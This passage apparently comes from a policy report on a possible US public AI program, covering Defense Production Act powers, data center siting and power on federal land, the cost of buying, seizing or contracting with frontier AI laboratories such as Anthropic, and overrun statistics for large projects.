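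In September, a second order gave the interior secretary similar powers over energy. The interior, energy and commerce secretaries can now use section 101(c) independently. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) sends energy disputes between secretaries to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if they affect military operations or defense infrastructure. For example, one secretary could support a data center while another supports a gas export terminal.

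The Interior Department issued its rule for rated orders and allocations in early December, mostly copying the Energy Department's rules. It skipped the usual proposal stage, citing the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025, and will take comments for 60 days after publication.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, but recent renewals have been short. The powers lapsed in October 2025 and returned in November, when Congress extended them to January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization law then extended them to September 30. A stopgap law signed in September extended them to December 11, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026). As of December 5, Congress had not passed another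 extension.

Congress will probably renew the powers again, perhaps in the next stopgap. The sections on voluntary agreements and protection from lawsuits are permanent, so they would survive a lapse. The Pentagon could also still place some compulsory orders under other laws, as it did when the Act lapsed around the 1991 Gulf War. But manufacturers may have less confidence in a ten-year purchase commitment when the law behind it keeps expiring.

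A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion as of August. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a version of its text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill.

CRS reads the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) as allowing Title I orders only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. But the restriction may be narrower, because the bill adds it to the subsection on controlling the civilian market, which doesn't apply to normal rated orders. If courts read it that way, the government could still rate an order for AI chips without an emergency, but it would need one to take over chip distribution. The bill would also limit that control to a year, with one possible extension of up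 to 180 days.

Either version would be a fairly low barrier, because the president declares national emergencies. The energy emergency might already cover the transformers. Chips for an AI laboratory would probably need a new declaration, which would draw more public attention and give opponents something to challenge.

The bill could also help a state program by letting agencies waive their own rules to buy critical technologies faster and by removing the need for an act of Congress to exceed the Title III spending limit. But it would require borrowers to repay the government before other creditors on any Title III loan, which could discourage private lenders from financing the same project.

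### Would ratings work quickly?

Companies already fill hundreds of thousands of rated orders each year, which is the best evidence that ratings would work quickly. A supplier must answer a rated order within weeks, and the government doesn't have to outbid other buyers. The Manhattan Project also used priority ratings. In September 1942, its new head, General Leslie Groves, obtained authority to use AAA, then the highest rating, for urgent needs.

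However, a high rating becomes less useful when too many orders have one. By 1942, the armed services had issued so many high ratings that they no longer guaranteed materials. The War Production Board then began to allot steel, copper and aluminum directly. A DX rating would work well for 100,000 chips, but an order for a third of the market would need something closer to rationing.

Lawsuits would probably not stop a small order. The Act protects a supplier from damages for delaying one customer's order to comply with a rating. Eastern Air Lines won about $25 million from McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1976, partly because the Act could excuse delays caused by military priorities. Customers who lose their place may not get compensation from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923),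 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer whose steel the government had taken during World War I.

The legal risk rises with the size of the order. Large technology companies could afford to challenge a program that delayed billions of dollars of their equipment, especially if they thought it was meant to help the government compete with them. A foreign customer might also sue Nvidia in a court that doesn't recognize the Act's protection. Using the Act to make an AI developer hand over its models would raise separate legal problems.

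Ratings would therefore help most at the start of a program, when it needs a few weeks of chip output or a batch of transformers and has nowhere else to get them quickly. The government would still have to pay full price for everything it ordered.

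## Where could the data centers go, and how would they get power?

The federal government owns enough suitable land for a public program and has already offered some of it to private AI developers. Electricity is much harder to arrange. A one-gigawatt site begun today would probably not reach full power until about 2030, mainly because of waits for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections.

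### What has happened on federal land

In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense Departments to find at least three sites each for private AI data centers. Developers would pay for construction and supply clean power, and the target was to have the sites running by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked it that July. His replacement order drops the clean power requirement, speeds up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, and directs agencies to offer land.

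The same month, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The largest project is at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease the PORTS-Pike campus.

| Site | Developer | Data center | Power supply | Who pays | Status in late 2026 |
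|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW | About 10 GW, nearly all gas | Private companies, plus $33.3 billion from Japan for gas plants | Ground broken in March; grid study still to come |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and 2.6 GW of batteries | Private investors, over $100 billion | Developer chosen in July; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW of gas, with nuclear later | Private developer, on terms still to be agreed | Chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
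| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | Nobody | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho | None announced | Not set | Not set | Private developer | Proposals requested in September 2025 |

The Paducah figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The Paducah project's price is about $56 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion. The difference probably comes from the power plant, batteries and newer chips. Kentucky's utility regulators still had to approve the power agreement when the department announced the project.

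*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) reports that the Department of Energy turned down the Oak Ridge proposals so it could concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, but might return to Oak Ridge later. *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (Nuclear News, 2025) describes the original request for proposals for Idaho.

The Air Force has a similar program. In October 2025 it invited companies to propose data centers on about 3,100 acres at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. Developers would pay for construction and power there too. It is unclear how many of the bases have found a developer.

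The three active Energy Department projects total 12.8 GW, less than the 14 to 18 GW that Berg and Ho's largest project would need but more than four times a leading laboratory's research and training capacity. However, the government would not own any of the computing. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says only that some capacity at Portsmouth could support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. A public program would have to rent from these developers or build on other land.

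### Taking one gigawatt from lease to operation

Savannah River is a good example because its planned data center is exactly one gigawatt. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, owns the land and chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases (NNSA, 2026).

The table shows how long each step usually takes. The times for grid connections, turbines and transformers come from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

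| Step | Usual time | Does federal ownership shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting land | Months | Yes, because there is nothing to buy and usually no local zoning vote |
| Federal environmental review | Up to one or two years, by law | No; a private site often needs no such review |
| State air and water permits | Weeks to more than a year | No |
| Grid connection | One to three years; up to seven in Northern Virginia | No |
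| Small gas turbines or engines | One to two years | No |
| Large gas turbines | Two to three years or more for delivery | No |
| Large transformers | Over two years on average, and up to five | Not by itself, though a rated order could |
| Buildings and cooling | One to three years | Only the security work |

Many of these steps can overlap, so the total is much shorter than their sum.

**Environmental review.** Leasing federal land normally requires a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. These reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, but a 2023 law set limits of one year for a short review and two for a full one. Agencies can move faster, and Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, reports that the administration was rushing to finish the review at Portsmouth. A hurried review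 gives opponents more to challenge in court, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies on these reviews.

State permits still apply on federal land. Salley (2026) reports in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that the Portsmouth developers have filed applications with Ohio's environmental agency and that their plans now include private land around the federal site. Permits can be quick, though. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks.

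Before connecting a data center to the grid, a utility has to study whether its lines can carry another gigawatt and then build whatever is missing. Connecting a new power plant can take longer than connecting a data center. In 2024, new generation projects above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval and another 35 months to start operating.

Federal backing has not removed this step at Portsmouth. Nearly seven months after the groundbreaking, the regional grid operator, PJM, had only filed its plan to study the project, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*.

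A laboratory could shorten its wait for power by agreeing to use less when the grid is strained. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if those centers cut their grid demand just 1% of the time. A state laboratory with few outside users could do this more easily than a company, because it could pause experiments without cutting off customers.

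**On-site power.** Developers increasingly burn gas on site while they wait for a grid connection. Small turbines and engines can be delivered soonest, but they cost more to run, and few contractors have experience running a gigawatt this way. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out of larger turbines through 2028, so a new buyer would wait until at least 2029 unless it took over another customer's order. Off-grid sites also need spare capacity in case a generator fails, which may be one reason Savannah River plans about twice as much generation as its data center needs.

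Nuclear power would come much later. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at Plant Vogtle across the river from the site, each took about a decade to build. Smaller designs might be quicker, but no American company has yet shown that at commercial scale.

**Transformers and switchgear.** Even a data center next to its own power plant needs transformers to change the voltage. Large transformers are built to order, which took about a year before the pandemic. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate faults, often arrives sooner, though the highest-voltage breakers can take as long as transformers.

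**Cooling water.** A one-gigawatt site that removed all its heat by evaporating water would use about 9.5 million gallons a day. The Savannah River normally carries several billion, so water is unlikely to delay this site. In a dry region, the builder could use closed-loop cooling, which needs far less water but more electricity.

If a program started at the beginning of 2027 and ordered everything at once, small gas units could power the first buildings in 2028, and the rest of the buildings could be ready in 2029. Large turbines would arrive in 2029 at the earliest and might take another year to install, so the wait for power would delay completion until around 2030. If the site relied on the grid instead, the completion date would depend on how long the utility's study and any new lines took.

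The best way to save time is to order equipment before the site has its permits. SB Energy did something similar at Portsmouth, where the Department of Energy had reported by March 2026 that the project had secured its high-voltage equipment and other items with long delivery times. A federal agency would find it difficult to order early without an appropriation, and it could not start at all under a stopgap funding law.

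Federal sites have an advantage in security. Savannah River already has guards and a controlled perimeter, which a laboratory handling classified work would otherwise have to set up. But old nuclear sites can be contaminated. The cleanup at Paducah will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

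### Is speed worth more than cheap power?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what matters most to a data center's owner. It covers 12 years of operating a hypothetical 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia GB200 chips in each of ten countries. The model takes rental income, subtracts costs and taxes, adds a resale value of eight times average yearly operating profit, and discounts future money at 6% a year after inflation.

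In the model, each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, is busy 70% of the time, and lasts four years. Each country's result is the average for two sites, one that waits for a grid connection and one that starts on its own gas power. The result for a US site is about $10 billion, and the table shows how much different changes would reduce it.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
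| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs immediately | $61 million |

In the model, a typical US project takes 24 months from approval to first operation. Only the United Arab Emirates is faster, at 22 months. Another year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth as a place to build.

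The cost of delay comes mostly from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion one year late reduces its value by 5.7%, or about $570 million, which is close to the model's estimate. The cost therefore depends on how profitable the site is.

The model's revenue estimate looks high. In the model, the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, or as much as $24 billion a year per gigawatt, while OpenAI appears to pay about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. Raising the modeled revenue by 5% raises the site's value by 8.5%. If lower revenue reduces the value at the same ratio, then with 11% less revenue, a one-year delay would cost no more than doubling the price of electricity. At the rate OpenAI appears to pay, doubling the price of electricity would probably cost more than the delay.

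Still, few developers choose between sites whose power prices differ by a factor of two. In the model, a 25% higher electricity price costs the owner only $110 million. The model also leaves out what an AI company gains by training a better AI system sooner, which could be worth far more than the rent.

A state program with no customers wouldn't lose rental income, but it would still have good reason to hurry. If $24 billion of servers and networking with a four-year life sat in storage for a year, they would lose about $6 billion in value, roughly eight times the yearly electricity bill for a gigawatt. At the recent rate of growth, the largest private data center would also become about 3.3 times bigger during that year.

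A government should usually accept higher power prices to open data centers sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and grid connections over subsidized electricity. They are also wary of using the Defense Production Act to decide who gets scarce equipment, because they think it could distort a fast-moving market.

### Local opposition

The administration is using federal land partly to get around growing local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Residents often object to the noise, water use, pollution from gas plants and risk of higher bills. Anderson and Roane counties, around Oak Ridge, have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these don't apply inside the city. The Energy Department did not give opposition as its reason for turning down the proposals there.

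Some opponents want a national pause. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy has called for one lasting 18 months, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium in Congress. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the congressional proposal is unlikely to become law, but they consider the opposition behind it a real political force.

Federal ownership can protect a building from a county zoning vote, but a gigawatt site also needs infrastructure beyond its boundary. Portsmouth requires new 765-kilovolt power lines, four substations and an interstate gas pipeline, and landowners and local officials can object to each.

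### Who pays for the extra electricity?

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills because utilities spread the cost of new power lines across everyone they serve, and because higher demand raises the price of generation.

The Union of Concerned Scientists examined local transmission plans in seven states served by the grid operator PJM and found 130 projects approved in 2024 because of data centers, at a cost of $4.36 billion. If utilities recovered a tenth of that each year from the roughly 25 million households in those states, the average household would pay about $17 more a year. Households would pay less if businesses covered their share. Virginia accounts for $2 billion of the total, or about $60 a year per household by the same calculation. These figures cover only one year's approvals, and later ones could add to the cost.

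Generation may be the bigger problem. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and the price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28. Even at the higher price, PJM could not buy enough capacity to meet its reserve target, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. Data center growth was a major cause, along with slow construction of new plants.

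Under the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, data center companies supply or buy their own power and pay for the lines they need. At Portsmouth, SB Energy will pay for the new transmission lines, pay a special rate whether or not it uses the power, and make spare electricity available to the grid. The government expects this to lower local bills.

Those terms would protect Ohio's customers well if SB Energy can keep paying for as long as the lines last. If it can't, regulators will have to decide who pays the remaining cost.

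A state program could afford to make the same promise, because at Portsmouth's prices the gas plants and power lines would raise the cost of a one-gigawatt data center by only about a tenth.

Even then, other customers' fuel costs could rise. Running 9.2 GW of efficient gas plants at full power would burn about 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than 1% of US production.

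## Is it cheaper to buy, take over or build a frontier laboratory?

Building a frontier laboratory costs much less than buying one. Just over half of Anthropic's shares would cost between $1.0 trillion and $1.4 trillion, at least nine times the price of data centers that would match a leading laboratory's research and training capacity. But a new laboratory would start without Anthropic's staff, models and paying customers. Seizing a laboratory would avoid the takeover premium but would probably need a new law. A contract costs the least for the first few years.

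| Route | Price | Time | Legal risk | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy half of Anthropic | $1.0–1.4 trillion | Months, once Congress provides the money | Low | Shares, but no control unless the founders and trust agree |
| Seize all of Anthropic | $1.6–2.1 trillion | Weeks, then years of lawsuits | High without a new law | The company and its debts, but perhaps not its staff |
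| Build research and training capacity | $80–115 billion, plus running costs | Around 2030 for a new gigawatt site | Low | Data centers, with no staff or methods |
| Contract for the same capacity | About $40 billion a year | Months | Low | Research and models on agreed terms |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI are worth

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, while *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) put its value at the debut at $1.3 trillion. On December 3, when the shares were at $118.86, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion.

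These figures use different share counts. The December figure implies 13.2 billion shares, and the $1.75 trillion figure implies about 18 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which also implies about 18 billion. The smaller count probably leaves out shares that don't trade on the exchange, such as the nonvoting shares held by Amazon and Google. A buyer would have to count those too, so $2.1 trillion is the better estimate for early December.

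OpenAI is still private. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20% to 40% above the market price. With a 30% premium, half of Anthropic would cost:

0.5 × $2.14 trillion × 1.3 ≈ $1.4 trillion

| Company | Valuation | Half at market price | Half with a 30% premium |
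|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 18 billion shares | $2.14 trillion | $1.07 trillion | $1.39 trillion |
| Anthropic, 13.2 billion shares | $1.57 trillion | $0.79 trillion | $1.02 trillion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $0.63 trillion | $0.81 trillion |

The top figure is about 4% of US GDP, ten times Apollo's share in its peak year. The figure also changes quickly. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 and rose by a third in the next two weeks. That rise added about $350 billion to the price of a half stake, more than the cost of building all of a leading laboratory's computing capacity.

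However, the government would own the shares afterwards. If they kept their market value, it would lose only the premium of $240 billion to $320 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also counted $131 billion in cash at the company in October, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the share sales added about $117 billion.

The best argument for buying a laboratory is that its customers would keep paying for much of the computing. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. But if the government moved the chips from serving customers to its own research, it would lose that revenue and much of the value of its shares.

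### Why a majority stake might not bring control

A government that bought every Anthropic share with ordinary voting rights would still have only 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share with the other 50.1%. That share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Another share, "Class T", belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

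The founders could lose control in two ways. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among ordinary shareholders, so a government with most of the ordinary shares would win the vote. The Class F share also disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the directors.

OpenAI would be just as hard to control through its shares. Its nonprofit parent owns 26% of the stock but appoints the whole board (Porcaro, 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*). Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory aren't for sale separately from their parent companies, and Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its stock. To buy a laboratory, the government would therefore have to negotiate with the people who already control it, who could ask for a higher price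 or for limits on what the government does with it.

Because Anthropic rents most of its computing power, a buyer would get few data centers and would inherit roughly $895 billion of commitments, including large deals that Cirrone and Chu describe as non-cancelable. The buyer would also depend on suppliers that have several interests in Anthropic. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic's computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November.

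### Seizing a company and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned during World War II could not charge extra for value created by the government's own need. By that logic, the government could probably avoid paying a takeover premium, so all of Anthropic would cost about $1.6 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

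A seizure can also delay payment, because the owners may have to sue for it afterwards. At 4% interest, each year of delay would add about $85 billion to a $2.1 trillion bill, roughly the price of the research data centers the government could have built instead.

Porcaro suggests seizing only the Class F and Class T shares, which would be much cheaper. These shares carry no claim on Anthropic's profits, but together they give their holders control of the company. Porcaro thinks compensation would be more than zero but perhaps far below the company's full value. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak case because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit.

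That price is very uncertain. The founders would argue that control of a $2 trillion company is worth a lot. If the seizure cut the share price by 20%, other shareholders would lose about $430 billion and would have a strong reason to sue. Porcaro also expects a court to be skeptical of such a novel approach.

The government could instead take only a copy of the model and its training code. This would cost less than taking the company, but the government would still have to pay, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

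**The president probably can't do any of this alone.** In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

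Title II of the Defense Production Act let Truman requisition property for defense, but his lawyers said its procedures were too slow for the crisis. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who seized a laboratory today would therefore have less support in the Act than Truman did, and opponents would cite the lapse as evidence that Congress didn't want presidents to have this power.

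The president might be able to take over a laboratory under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which allows the seizure of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. The law was written for goods and factories, and no court has decided whether it covers an AI laboratory. A new act of Congress would be a much safer legal basis, though the incoming Democratic majority has little reason to give President Trump that power.

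### What past takeovers cost

The United States has taken control of many companies, sometimes at very low cost.

| Takeover | What the government took | What it paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Nearly all major lines | Owners' usual profits; a loss of about $1.1 billion | Returned in 1920 |
| Kimball Laundry, 1942 | An Omaha laundry, for the Army | About $70,000 a year in rent | Supreme Court ruled that it also owed for lost customers |
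| Pewee Coal, 1943 | A mine facing a strike | About $2,200 for operating losses | Returned within six months |
| AIG, 2008 | 79.9% of the insurer | $85 billion loan; up to $182 billion of support in all | Gain of about $23 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Control, and rights to 79.9% of the shares | About $190 billion | About $300 billion in dividends |
| General Motors, 2009 | 61% of the carmaker | About $50 billion | Loss of about $11 billion |

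The wartime seizures were cheap mainly because they were temporary, and the existing managers often kept running the business. The seizure of Kimball Laundry is the closest parallel to taking over an AI company. The Army used the whole plant for more than three years, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner deserved compensation for the customers it lost. A laboratory that stopped serving the public for that long would lose most of its customers, and the government might have to compensate its owners for that loss.

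The rescues of 2008 and 2009 were cheap for a different reason, which is that the companies were failing and their owners had little to bargain with. AIG's former chief executive sued through his company, Starr International, and in 2015 a trial judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand AIG shares in return for its loan. The judge awarded no damages, because the shareholders would have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that Starr had no right to bring the claim.

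A financially healthy laboratory would cost far more, but AI companies may not stay healthy. Anthropic's commitments are more than three times the cash it had after its share sale. If its revenue fell and lenders withdrew, the government could offer a rescue in return for control, as it did with AIG. A takeover would cost least then, and it would keep a working team together when the alternative might be bankruptcy. However, many Democrats in Congress now oppose this kind of bailout.

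### Could the government compel a laboratory to work for it?

The government might not need to own a laboratory if it could order one to do the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act's priority and allocation powers to centralize AGI development without literal nationalization. If the government claimed enough computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

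The Pentagon came close to testing the Defense Production Act in 2026. Anthropic's contract barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted his terms by that Friday, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

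Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. The Act is easiest to apply to something a company already sells, such as access to Claude. Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would be closer to ordering a new product, and running a research program for the state would go further. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* objected that Congress passed the law to mobilize industry in emergencies.

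Anthropic refused, and the government stopped buying from it instead of compelling it. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, with a six-month transition. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the courts would reject the designation.

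They were only partly right, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and the courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2–1 majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its political views. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

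These rulings concern the government's right to stop using a product. They don't settle whether it could force an unwilling laboratory to build one.

### What a new laboratory couldn't buy quickly

No law would make researchers stay after a takeover. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave within a few days, and the board soon reinstated him. Staff may also object to working for the military. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, even though Anthropic competes with their employers.

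A state laboratory would have to attract leading AI researchers, who earn far more than the limit of about $200,000 on ordinary federal salaries. A contractor could run the laboratory and pay more, as contractors do at most national laboratories.

Companies have bought parts of teams for much less than a whole laboratory would cost. In 2024, Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million to license Inflection AI's models and hire most of its staff, and Google paid about $2.7 billion for a similar deal with Character.AI. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's new laboratory. A government could try the same, although today's leading teams would probably cost more.

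The methods are harder to transfer. A laboratory's training code is written for its own mix of chips, and its researchers know which ideas have already failed. The laboratory also has data and practice tasks that took years to develop. A few researchers hired from the laboratory would bring some of this knowledge, but they couldn't legally bring its code.

Still, newcomers can catch up. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, started in 2023 and about 19 months later released Grok 3, which was close to the best models then available. It had experienced researchers and had built a huge data center unusually fast. A government that rented chips while building its own sites might manage something similar.

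Building also has advantages that buying or taking over a laboratory lacks. The government would own the models and code outright, could design the site for classified work, and wouldn't inherit an existing company's commitments. If the project failed, the private laboratories would still exist.

### Contracting as a middle route

A contract would let the government use a laboratory's staff, methods and code without changing who owns it. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks and had built custom models for national security agencies.

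A frontier research program would cost far more than that contract: about $40 billion a year for staff and rented research and training capacity, before the laboratory's profit. At that rate, the money needed to buy half of Anthropic would pay for 25 to 35 years of contracts. If the cost tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on compute has, the same money would run out in the fourth year.

The main weakness of buying is that the company can refuse terms or limit what its product does. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The Pentagon was also unsure whether Claude would work as intended in an overseas military operation.

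The government could reduce this risk by hiring at least two laboratories and settling the permitted uses before it pays. It could also ask that a third party hold the model and code in escrow and release them if the laboratory fails or breaks the contract. A laboratory would charge a lot for that, since the model and code are most of what it owns.

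## Do governments deliver large technical projects on time and on budget?

Large technical projects usually finish late or over budget, whether a government or a company runs them. The size of the overrun seems to depend heavily on how unusual the project is. Solar farms, which are built from thousands of identical panels, cost about what their builders expect, while nuclear plants on average cost more than twice what their builders expect. An AI data center falls between the two. Delay would do more harm to a data center than to a solar farm or nuclear plant, because chips bought for an unfinished building go out of date.

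### What the overrun statistics show

The largest source of evidence is Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects. Flyvbjerg studies project planning at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports his finding that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken, using the 11,011 public and private projects, of 23 types, that had usable figures. The table gives inflation-adjusted results for nine of the types.

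| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Defense | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
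| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Data centers don't have their own category. The 73% average overrun for IT, which looks like the closest substitute, is misleading because a minority of projects accounts for all of it. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarizes a 2025 paper that used the same data and found that only 41% of IT projects went over budget, but the 18% that overran by more than half did so by 453% on average. Those figures imply that the other 82% came in about 12% under budget on average.

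Cost overruns have what statisticians call a fat tail. Among projects that have already gone badly wrong, the chance that the final cost exceeds *x* times the budget falls roughly in proportion to *x*^−α, so a smaller α means more extreme overruns. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, a 2025 paper by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, found a fatter tail for IT than for any other project type, with an α of 0.92. At that value, an IT project that has reached twice its budget has a 53% chance of reaching four times its budget. When α is 1 or less, the average overrun has no stable value and tends to keep rising as researchers add projects.

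An earlier study, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues' *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), found a milder tail, equivalent to an α of 1.3. Most of the projects it covered were small. The average budget was $6.6 million and the largest was under $600 million, less than a sixtieth of the price of a one-gigawatt data center. The worst overrun was on a software customization job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

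In that sample, public IT projects cost 2.1 times their budgets on average and private ones 1.4 times, but the typical project in both groups finished close to budget. Delays were more common than cost overruns. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that public-sector IT projects took 24% longer than planned on average, even though the typical one had no cost overrun.

### Can the sample be trusted?

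*Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024) points out that the database is not freely accessible, so other researchers can't easily check the figures. The database also covers only construction costs, which is a serious gap for an AI program that would have to replace its chips every few years.

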